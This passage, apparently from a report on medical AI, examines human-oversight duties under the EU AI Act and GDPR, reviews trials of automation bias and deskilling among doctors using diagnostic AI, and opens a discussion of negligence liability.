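Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures that suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. The manufacturer can build them in, for example with a screen that hides the result until the radiologist has entered her own reading. It can also specify measures for the hospital to carry out, such as a monthly audit.

Paragraph 4 lists what the manufacturer must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

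- (a) understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults and unexpected performance;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system advises people who make decisions;
- (c) interpret the output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available;
- (d) decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
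- (e) intervene in its operation or bring it safely to a halt, with a stop button or something similar.

A black box can probably satisfy all five points. A radiologist who knows that a tool often misses nodules behind the heart understands one of its limitations, even if she cannot tell why it missed this one. Point (c) requires her to know what a score of 0.8 means, but not how the software arrived at it. The paragraph therefore does little about the strange errors that Herrmann and colleagues described, because she cannot recognise them from a tool's general record. A stop button is also of limited use when the software gives advice about one film at a time, so for most diagnostic tools the power to disregard the result matters most.

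Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border control. This is close to Kempt and Nagel's second opinion, but it applies even when there is no disagreement. There is no such rule for diagnosis. Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto conclude in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (2025) that the Act prevents systems that support clinical decisions from working fully autonomously. That seems to go further than the text of Article 14, which requires people to be able to overrule a diagnostic system but leaves open whether a doctor must review each case.

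### The hospital's duties and the patient's rights

A hospital that uses the software is a "deployer" and has its own duties under *Article 26* (European Commission online text). It must follow the manufacturer's instructions, monitor how the system works and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the hospital controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system and tell the manufacturer or distributor and the authorities.

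Neither article places a duty on the radiologist as overseer. Her duties come from her contract, her profession and the law of negligence. The Act regulates the conditions under which she works, although a court might later expect more of her because of her role as overseer.

Articles 26 and 86 give patients little. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system, but only for the uses listed in Annex III. The European Commission's online text of *Article 86* applies the same limit to the right to an explanation. Under that right, a person can get a clear account of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful. A patient whose cancer was missed by a chest X-ray tool has no such right if the tool is high-risk only because it is a medical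 device.

Annex III does include emergency patient triage. If software that reorders the X-ray queue in an emergency department counts as triage, a patient who waited too long could demand an explanation under the Act, while a patient with a wrong diagnosis would have to rely on national law or on the doctor's professional duty to explain what happened. There seems to be no good reason to treat the two patients differently.

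### Which date applies

Under the original timetable, all of the Act's rules would have applied by August 2027. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time, so the Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties. They apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to systems under Annex I. For most diagnostic software, the later date applies to the duties in both Article 14 and Article 26.

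Many tools will avoid the duties for longer because the European Parliament and Council exempted systems already on the market before the relevant date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers every copy of a model. If a manufacturer sells the first copy in 2027 and doesn't change the design, a private hospital could buy another in 2029, and neither the manufacturer nor the hospital would have any duties under these articles. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, which may apply to many public hospitals, depending on how courts interpret "public authorities".

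The scope of Article 14 could also narrow. By August 2027 the Commission must specify which of the Act's requirements can be limited for products whose own safety laws give equal or better protection. Articles 9 to 15 are among the candidates, so the Commission might limit the manufacturer's duty to enable oversight and rely on device law instead. The hospital's duties would remain, because Article 26, which sets them out, is not on the list.

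Until August 2028, the Act mainly requires a hospital that uses such software to support its staff's "AI literacy". The Omnibus weakened this duty too, so hospitals must take measures to develop their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level. Device law and the ordinary law of negligence apply in the meantime.

### A chest X-ray tool in practice

Suppose a hospital buys a newly designed chest X-ray tool in 2029. Before anyone uses it, the manufacturer has to supply instructions that describe its limitations, ideally with separate error rates for small nodules, older machines and patients with implants. The hospital has to check that its X-ray machines and patients resemble those the manufacturer designed the tool for. It must choose radiologists to oversee the tool, train them and make clear that they may overrule it or ask for it to be switched off. It would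 also be sensible to decide how many films each radiologist can read in an hour, since they have little real authority over the tool if they don't have time to disagree with it.

The radiologist could look at the film and record her opinion before revealing the tool's result and making her decision. If she overrules the tool, she would note the reason. The Act does not prescribe this order, but following it is probably the best protection against automation bias, and it produces evidence the hospital can use later.

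Afterwards, the hospital compares the results with later scans and biopsies. If the tool begins to miss more nodules after the hospital installs a new X-ray machine, the hospital must find out why and may have to stop using the tool. It must also report any serious incident. The Act's definition includes any incident or malfunction that leads directly or indirectly to death or serious harm to someone's health. It is less clear whether one missed cancer counts as an "incident" if the tool's error rate is no higher than the manufacturer advertised. Medical device law has its own reporting rules, which may matter more here.

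Article 26 requires the hospital to keep the system's automatic logs, where it controls them, for a suitable period of at least six months. Six months is too short for lung cancer. The man in this report's first example learned of his cancer a year after his scan, and a hospital that kept logs only for the minimum period would have deleted his by then. The logs may also show only what the software did. An article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that deployers will have to show evidence of how they use, monitor and log each system and how they deal with problems. The article is about Annex III systems, but the point applies equally to a hospital.

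The most useful record would contain the radiologist's opinion before she saw the tool's result, the result itself, her final report, the time she spent, and what the patient turned out to have. With this record, a hospital can check whether oversight prevents errors. On a yes-or-no question, oversight leads to fewer errors than always following the tool only if more than half of her overrides are right.

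In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the radiologist and the system disagreed about 185, and always following the system led to 50 errors. If she overrules it 40 times, the number of errors falls to 40 if she is right in 25 of those cases, but rises to 60 if she is right in only 15. Either way, a log showing 40 overrides would look like conscientious oversight. If she never overrules the system, she has not changed any diagnoses, although following it may have been the right policy.

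These figures count a missed cancer and a false alarm equally, and the hospital may never find out who was right about patients who do not come back. Still, such a record would be better evidence of oversight than a signature. The time stamps alone can show, for example, that a radiologist approved 100 films in ten minutes, which is too fast for any real oversight.

### Two other legal routes to a human decision

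Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include explicit consent, and the conditions are stricter for health data. Someone who has consented can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

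A hospital would normally reply that its radiologist makes the decision. The EU Court of Justice weakened that reply in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank decided. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal. If Article 22 of the GDPR had covered only the bank's final step, the woman could not have obtained the relevant information from the bank, which did not have it.

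If radiologists nearly always adopt a tool's result, a patient could argue that the tool's classification is the decision. Whether a court would agree is uncertain, because the SCHUFA case concerned contracts and a score that one company passed to another. But the Court looked at the score's actual influence. Article 14 concerns what an overseer is able to do, so a hospital could comply with it even if its radiologists accepted every result. Under the SCHUFA test, that habit would count against the hospital.

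The GDPR also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. According to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, this right may limit the practical effect of the AI Act's own right to an explanation. The AI Act's right, set out in Article 86, applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The GDPR may be the better route for a patient whose diagnostic software falls outside Annex III, provided the patient can show that the decision was in effect automated.

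In the United States, a 2016 law exempts software that advises health professionals from the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) rules for medical devices if it meets four conditions. One is that the professional can independently review the basis of the software's recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them. The FDA's guidance, revised in January 2026, recommends that developers describe in plain language the intended patients, the data the software needs, how the algorithm works and how it performed in testing. Software for urgent decisions does not meet this condition because a doctor would not have time for the review.

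The chest X-ray tool cannot use this exemption, however clear its explanations are, because another condition excludes software that analyses medical images. It must therefore meet the FDA's rules for devices. A program that reads a patient's written record and recommends a blood test could qualify. American law uses independent review to decide which software the FDA can exempt from those rules, whereas European law requires oversight of riskier products. The FDA's test is closer to Coeckelbergh's demand that a doctor understand what she is doing, but it offers patients the least in image analysis, where they might want it most because many of the black boxes are there.

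### Able to oversee, but not overseeing

Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the AI Act names, and the legislative history does not explain why. Researchers had studied it long before modern AI, for example in aviation. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act relies too heavily on providers to address it. Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, but its causes include both the design of the system and the setting in which people use it. A provider can warn about over-reliance and redesign the screen, but it cannot control whether one radiologist has to read 200 films on a night shift.

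Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that authorities can easily enforce a duty about awareness. An inspector can check that a training course covered automation bias, but not whether a radiologist had it in mind during a night shift. A radiologist who is aware of the bias may also still fail to resist it. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards for the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI, which would at least give inspectors something more definite to check.

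The strongest reply to them is that Article 14 requires systems that people can oversee "effectively", and Article 26 requires the hospital to provide training and support. Read generously, these words could cover workload. But Article 26 also leaves the hospital free to organise its own resources, and neither article sets a minimum time per film or a maximum rate of missed errors. A hospital can therefore comply with both on paper even if its overseers catch almost no errors. Experiments are needed to find out whether doctors do catch them.

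Giorgetti and colleagues describe a hypothetical clinic that introduces a system for detecting sepsis or planning cancer treatment that outperforms humans in research. The clinic makes its physicians "controllers", who only approve or flag the results, and gives them more patients because checking is quicker than examining. The physicians soon accept almost every result. If a patient then comes to harm, the physician may become a "liability sponge", as Giorgetti and colleagues put it, borrowing from Elish and Hwang. The idea is much the same as Porter and colleagues' "liability sink".

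The Act does not decide who pays compensation, but Giorgetti and colleagues think it may influence courts by making the physician a supervisor. They doubt that full liability is fair when she had no real control. Their doubt is persuasive, and once Article 26 applies, her lack of control could help her defence. If the clinic gave her too little time to read the results, it arguably failed to give her the support that Article 26 requires. The staffing rota would then be as useful to her lawyer as the software's log. A physician who had plenty of time but never looked at the results could not use this defence.

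### Oversight before the system acts

It is hard to watch a system for errors and step in when needed, because people's attention drifts and they get used to alarms. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that people should do more of the oversight before a system acts. Their paper concerns AI agents, which pursue goals through many steps with little supervision. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's email. If she approved every message, the agent would save her no time, but if she looked only at overall patterns, she would notice some harms too late.

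She should instead set in advance what Baum and colleagues call a "normative agenda", which contains rules, values and the conditions under which the agent must hand a matter back to her. Afterwards she reads the logs and the agent's justifications, and revises the agenda. The proposal builds on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's description of a supervisor, who plans a task, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes and learns from the result. When monitoring becomes impractical, the supervisor has to rely more on planning and learning. Baum and colleagues present this approach as an addition to ordinary oversight, since the agenda determines when a person has to step in.

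A chest X-ray tool usually gives one result at a time, so the problem is less severe, but the idea could work well where a hospital wants software to clear normal films without a radiologist reading them. The head of radiology might allow this only for adults without implants, send every uncertain result and every film from a new machine to a doctor, and have someone re-read 50 cleared films a week. She would suspend the arrangement if that person found more than an agreed number of errors.

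Baum and colleagues think such oversight is arguably compatible with Article 14. The article allows measures to vary with a system's autonomy, but it also requires that people be able to oversee the system during use and disregard its output in any particular situation. Rules set in advance would not be enough if nobody could intervene later. The legal argument for compatibility therefore depends on the weekly checks and the referrals to a doctor.

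They defend "strict moral answerability", under which the person who set the agenda owes an explanation for harm whether or not she was at fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. This develops the later view of Kiener, a co-author. If no doctor saw a patient's film, the head of radiology would owe the patient the same kind of explanation that the medical director who relied on a system for all skin checks would owe.

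Two heads of radiology could also write identical rules, yet only one might have to face a bereaved family. Baum and colleagues discuss this problem of moral luck and the danger that an agenda creates an illusion of control. That danger seems serious in a hospital, where the person who writes the rules may depend on the manufacturer's figures.

Their account is most useful for investigating an error, because it separates failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection. The hospital may have chosen a bad rule, such as letting the tool clear films of patients with old scars. An engineer may have entered the rule wrongly, or the software may have failed to follow it. Or the rule may have been sound, but everyone skipped the weekly re-reading because the department was short of staff. In that case, the family should probably start with whoever set the rota.

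## A randomised trial of doctors told how responsibility is shared

A doctor who is free to overrule an AI system may still let its mistakes through, possibly because she checks less carefully when she thinks someone else shares the responsibility. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) tested whether telling doctors who is responsible changes their diagnoses.

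The researchers recruited 105 licensed hospital doctors through a Chinese online platform, randomly assigned them to four groups, and dropped nine who failed attention checks, which left 24 in each group. Each doctor worked through ten written cases, five easy and five difficult, adapted from China's national medical licensing examination. For each case, the doctor gave a diagnosis, rated their confidence in it, and then saw a diagnosis and rationale from GPT-5.2, a language model made by OpenAI. Doctors could revise their diagnosis only if it differed from the model's.

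The groups differed only in what they read on screen about responsibility. One group read that the doctor was fully responsible, and another that the doctor and the AI's developers shared responsibility equally. In the third group, which Liu and Wu call "dynamic", a reminder of responsibility appeared when the doctor and the AI disagreed. The control group saw none of these messages.

| Group | Final accuracy | Difference from control, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Calibration gap | Difference from control (95% confidence interval) |
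|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | | 0.150 | |
| Full physician responsibility | 59.6% | +0.4 (−8.9 to 9.8) | 0.193 | +0.043 (−0.038 to 0.124) |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | −9.6 (−19.9 to 0.7) | 0.383 | +0.233 (0.139 to 0.326) |
| Reminder on disagreement | 71.7% | +12.5 (4.3 to 20.7) | 0.040 | −0.110 (−0.179 to −0.040) |

The calibration gap is the difference between a doctor's confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and her accuracy, so a smaller gap is better. A confidence interval is the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well.

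Doctors who saw the reminder got about one more case in ten right than the control group. Telling doctors that they were fully responsible made no detectable difference. Telling them that responsibility was shared equally clearly worsened calibration and may have reduced accuracy, though the interval for the effect on accuracy just includes zero. Liu and Wu suggest that doctors who share responsibility leave some of the thinking to the AI, much like the bystander effect that worried Bleher and Braun. They also say that their results contradict the legal idea of the doctor as "captain of the ship", because doctors were no more accurate when they were solely responsible.

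### What the reminder may have done

The result for doctors told they had full responsibility is weaker evidence than it looks. Doctors usually assume they are responsible for their patients, as all 17 dermatologists interviewed by Göndöcs and Dörfler did, so the on-screen statement may have told this group nothing new. It also carried no penalty, so the trial cannot show how fear of a lawsuit affects a doctor treating a real patient.

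The reminder mentioned responsibility, but it also gave the doctor a reason to stop and think about the disagreement. A message that just said "check this again" might have worked equally well. Liu and Wu did not test such a message or measure how responsible the doctors felt. They accept that diffusion of responsibility is only a plausible explanation of their results.

Another randomised trial suggests that a prompt can help without mentioning responsibility. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training worked on six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher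 than the others. But the traffic light also gave them information about the quality of the advice, unlike a reminder of responsibility.

In Liu and Wu's secondary results, doctors in the equal-sharing and reminder groups agreed with the AI more than the others did and changed their diagnoses more often, with no significant difference between the two groups. All four groups had similar accuracy before they saw the advice, yet these two finished 22 points apart, so they must have changed different diagnoses or changed them in different ways. Liu and Wu do not report how often GPT-5.2 was right, so we cannot tell whether doctors in the more accurate group were better at rejecting bad advice or at accepting good advice. Both groups also reported a lighter mental load and better collaboration, so doctors' satisfaction with an arrangement seems to be a poor guide to its safety.

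The calibration gap of 0.040 probably compares a doctor's average confidence with her overall accuracy. If it were measured on individual cases, a doctor who was right in 72% of them could have a gap that small only if she was nearly certain whenever she was right and had almost no confidence whenever she was wrong. A doctor can get the average right without knowing which of her diagnoses are wrong, which is what she needs to know when deciding whether to overrule a machine.

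The gain from the reminder is probably not due to chance, since it would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for the six comparisons of accuracy between groups. Its size is much less certain. With 24 doctors in each group, it could be anywhere from four to 21 points. The doctors knew which arrangement they were in, and they worked on exam cases with no patient waiting. Liu and Wu specified their outcomes in advance but registered the trial only afterwards, which the journal's editor allowed as an exception because the risk of bias seemed low. They warn that doctors who see the reminder every day might stop noticing it.

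### When the advice is wrong

Other researchers have tested more directly whether doctors catch errors, by deliberately giving them wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes the best-known experiment, which dates from 2023, before most doctors had used a language model. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. They made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

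When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced ones, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong. The figures probably overstate the danger in a real clinic, where such systems make far fewer errors, but they show that radiologists who can read a mammogram may still lack the confidence to contradict a machine.

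Software can also mislead by failing to mark an abnormality, as it did with the man's lung nodule. Sánchez reports an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from the British health service examined 60 cases with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without it and 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers chose an unusually large number of cases that the AI got wrong. The result still bears on how much a radiologist is to blame, because if she would probably have found the nodule without the software, the hospital's decision to install it partly explains why she missed it.

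Language models give reasons as well as results, which might make their errors easier to spot. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical journal's summary service. Half the doctors received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

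Doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The difference was 18.3 points for the doctor's first choice of diagnosis. Since the flawed advice contained errors in only half the cases, the effect on those cases was presumably about twice as large.

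The trial shows that the training did not fully protect doctors from bad AI advice. It cannot show whether the training helped, because every participant received it. There was also no group without AI, so part of the difference between the groups may come from good advice that one group missed, rather than from bad advice. Other evidence suggests that bad advice does harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals who were less accurate with wrong AI recommendations than without AI. According to the same article, junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong results more often.

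In another experiment that Sánchez describes, the same incorrect advice harmed doctors' accuracy to a similar extent whether it came from an AI system or a human expert. Kempt and Nagel's second doctor could therefore mislead the first just as the software could.

AI advice can mislead doctors even when it comes with evidence. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology doctors 16 written questions each. After answering, the doctors saw the answer from CORA, an AI system that looks up and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether each citation supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

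CORA was wrong in 48 decisions where the doctor had been right at first. In 25 of these, doctors thought none of the citations supported CORA, and they kept their own answer 23 times. In the other 23, they thought at least one citation did, and they kept their answer only eight times. The numbers are small, and the cases were grouped by the doctors' own judgement of the citations, so other differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. But the result fits Pozzi and colleagues' warning that an explanation can make people feel justified in accepting a bad result. A doctor who followed CORA could give her patient a reason and even a reference, which might satisfy a demand for answerability, and still have abandoned the correct diagnosis.

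### Doctors alone, doctors with AI and AI alone

One argument for having a human make the final decision is that it prevents errors. We can repeat the calculation from the melanoma example for real doctors, using Chanda and colleagues' counts.

Over 736 decisions, the doctors made 215 errors alone and 128 with CORA's help. They would have made 92 if they had accepted every answer from CORA. In 219 of the decisions, only one of them was right at first, CORA in 171 and the doctor in 48. To make fewer than 92 errors, the doctors had to keep right answers in these cases about 3.6 times as often as wrong ones. They kept 65% of their right answers and stayed wrong in 36% of the cases in which CORA could have corrected them, a ratio of 1.8.

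Other studies show a similar pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 to some of 50 doctors, chosen at random, in addition to ordinary reference works. Sánchez reports that this hardly changed their scores, although GPT-4 alone did much better than either group. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tried to improve on this in a trial of 70 doctors, using a version of GPT-4 that compared its assessment with the doctor's and discussed the differences. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* pooled many studies, but only three measured doctors with AI help.

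| Study and measure | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, reasoning score | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, reasoning score | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% or 90% |
| Chanda and colleagues, correct answers | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% (calculated from their counts) |
| *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography*, share of fractures found | 83% | 88% | 89% |

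Everett and colleagues give two figures for AI alone, 90% in their summary and 87% in their results, and neither differed significantly from the figures for doctors who used it. The lower figure for doctors with AI comes from those who wrote down their own answers first, and the higher one from those who consulted the AI first. The overall difference between these groups could easily be chance, but those who consulted the AI first did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and the next steps. Years of experience made no significant difference.

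This complicates the advice that a doctor should record her opinion before she sees the system's result, because she may be less accurate that way when the system is better than she is. Recording it first may not even produce two independent opinions. Everett and colleagues instructed their system to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but judging from the transcripts, those answers seem to have influenced it anyway.

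*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay published in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026, argues from such results that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, a human who is there to correct its errors will probably make the care worse. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), the essay relies partly on a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. The analysis found that working together improved results where humans were better than the AI, but that where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone. Two of the essay's four authors have financial interests in medical AI, and the essay acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulations.

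"Worse" here means worse than the AI alone. In most of the trials above, doctors still did better with AI than without it. But the essay's argument is hard to dismiss for the narrow task of diagnosing a written case, because doctors with AI did not score higher than AI alone in any of the table's four comparisons. Liu and Wu's doctors might also have done better by copying the AI's answers. Chanda and colleagues found that GPT-5, an earlier model than the one in Liu and Wu's trial, answered 92.7% of 2,207 dermatology questions correctly without help.

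The American Medical Association disagrees with the essay. Its chief executive, John Whyte, asked in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. Patients' preferences may be a good reason to keep doctors in charge, but they do not show that doctors prevent errors.

A stronger objection is that "AI alone" in these experiments usually relied on someone who had already questioned and examined the patient and written down the findings that mattered. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) used a more realistic set-up, in which 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The AI assistant's only input was the conversation, so the information it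 received depended on what the doctor asked. With its help, the doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of cases, compared with 62.3% without it. One author works for the company that makes the assistant.

When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave a matching diagnosis in 55.8% of cases. Doctors who could not see it made the same mistake in 38.8% of cases. The difference was not statistically significant, so it is not clear evidence of automation bias. Some cases mislead both doctors and machines, so their errors are probably less independent than assumed in the melanoma example.

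Doctors can also ignore good advice. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a randomised study of 227 radiologists in which AI assistance did not, on average, improve their reading of chest X-rays, though the system was more accurate than most of them. The radiologists gave its results too little weight. Doctors trust machines both too much and too little, and both mistakes are likely if they cannot tell which results are good.

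One way to avoid the problem is to combine two opinions so that neither party decides alone. In *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound*, a formula averaged the AI's probability with a senior doctor's confidence. The combination was right in 98.1% of cases, compared with 97% for the AI and 96.8% for the senior doctors. The doctor's knowledge improved the result, but the decision came from a rule, so a patient would need somebody to answer for that rule.

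The best evidence for doctors working with AI comes from real patients in the Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI support. A clinician still made the final decision. The trial shows that this arrangement was better than two radiologists without AI, but because it did not test AI alone, it does not show that the clinician's decision made it better.

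### Losing the skill to disagree

A doctor can catch an AI system's mistakes only if she could have reached the right diagnosis herself. If she loses that ability from lack of practice, her final decision becomes less valuable, even if she is still willing to overrule the system.

The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. Sánchez reports that they compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share of examinations that found an adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

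The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so different patients or seasonal changes could explain some of the drop. Three months is also too short to show whether the effect lasts. Sánchez found no other direct evidence of lost skill. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* instead predicts that AI will make doctors better, citing higher detection rates when they use it. In one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. Both findings could be true, since AI may help doctors find more while they use it but leave them finding less when it is switched off.

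If the loss of skill is real, it matters for responsibility as well as safety. A doctor who misses a growth because her skill has faded does not seem to deserve much blame if her hospital required her to use the software and never gave her time to practise without it. The hospital could reduce the risk by scheduling some examinations without AI and checking the results. Now that the Polish study has been published, managers would find it harder to say they could not have known about the risk.

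### Safer support and weaker responsibility

Doctors often accept bad advice and reject good advice, so a designer might prefer to give them support that leaves fewer ways to go wrong. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) argue that such support can make people safer overseers while also making them less responsible.

The researchers asked 274 members of the public to watch videos from a self-flying delivery drone and to step in when it ran into trouble. In each of ten emergencies, the screen showed six possible actions. Depending on the participant's group, a simulated AI left all six available or blocked some as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the first nine emergencies, the AI never blocked the correct action. In the last, every action led to a crash, so all participants experienced a crash before they answered questions about responsibility.

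Participants with a single option made better and faster decisions than the others. They also felt less responsible, less knowledgeable and less like a cause of the crash. Accuracy and felt responsibility did not differ significantly between participants with two, four and six options, so support improved performance only when it removed the choice.

Faas and colleagues explain this with conditions close to the control and knowledge conditions, except that they ask whether the overseer contributed causally to the harm. If a machine leaves her only one action, she contributes little, and blaming her would make her a scapegoat. They also warn against "pseudo-choices", such as a do-nothing option that cannot solve the problem, and recommend removing bad options as long as a meaningful choice remains. They ask whether the law should require human oversight at all where the overseer adds nothing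 to safety.

The argument is persuasive, but the experiment supports it less directly than it seems to, because feeling responsible differs from being responsible. Nobody could have prevented the crash in the last emergency, whether they had one option or six, yet people with more options felt more responsible for it. They seem to have been responding to the appearance of choice. A hospital could exploit this by giving radiologists several buttons to press, which might make them feel responsible for errors they could not have prevented.

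The experiment also doesn't show that the responsibility disappears. If a radiologist could only confirm a nodule detector's result, she would have little control over the report and could explain little of the reasoning behind it. But someone would have decided to remove her other options, and the patient could reasonably ask that person why.

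## Mock juries and the missed brain bleed: negligence law

A patient who wants compensation for a wrong diagnosis usually has to prove that somebody was negligent. Suppose a man comes to hospital with stroke symptoms. If a clot is the cause, doctors can give him t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots, but it can do great harm if his brain is bleeding, so he has a CT scan to rule that out. The hospital's AI system flags a bleed, but the radiologist sees none and reports the scan as clear. The doctors give the drug, the bleeding gets worse, and the man suffers permanent brain damage.

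To win his claim, he must prove that the radiologist owed him a duty of care, that she breached it, that he suffered harm, and that the breach caused the harm. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same requirements in American and German law. Duty and harm are easy to show here. Causation is fairly clear too, because the doctors would not have given the drug if she had reported the bleed. The man with the missed lung nodule would find causation harder to prove, because he would have to show that finding the cancer a year earlier would probably have changed what happened to him.

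Causation is even harder to prove for a patient who sues the hospital for installing bad software, because he has to show that the radiologist would have found his cancer without it. The eye-tracking study of breast-screening readers suggests that readers sometimes miss cancers they would have found without the software, but an average doesn't prove that this happened to any one patient. Most legal argument about doctors who use AI, however, concerns breach.

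### How the standard of care is proved

A doctor breaches her duty if she falls below the standard of care. Courts traditionally set that standard by custom, requiring the skill and knowledge that other doctors normally have. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports that courts in some American jurisdictions now ask what a reasonable physician would have done. Under either test, a radiologist can miss a bleed without being negligent if a competent colleague might have missed it too.

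Expert witnesses supply most of the evidence. In the United States, each side hires its own, and a lay jury decides which to believe. German courts appoint an independent expert, whose opinion often decides the case. Only a fraction of American claims reach a jury, but the verdict a jury would probably reach affects how much the parties settle for.

Experts can describe an established custom more easily than one that is still forming. One hospital may show its radiologists the AI's result before they read the scan and another only afterwards, and perhaps neither has a rule for what radiologists should do when they disagree with the result.

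### Eight outcomes for a doctor with AI advice

In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) worked out how existing American law would apply to such a doctor. In their example, an AI system recommends a dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer. The dose may be standard or non-standard, and it may be right or wrong for her. The doctor can follow the advice or reject it and give the other dose, so there are eight possible outcomes.

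| AI's advice | Right for this patient? | Doctor follows it | Doctor rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Yes | No injury, no liability | Injury and liability |
| Standard care | No | Injury, no liability | No injury, no liability |
| Non-standard care | Yes | No injury, no liability | Injury, no liability |
| Non-standard care | No | Injury and liability | No injury, no liability |

The doctor is liable in only two of the eight outcomes. In both, she departed from standard care and the patient was harmed. The AI's advice doesn't change this pattern, because a doctor who gives standard care is not liable, whatever the system recommended. In two other outcomes, the patient is injured and has no claim, and in one of these the AI had recommended the right dose.

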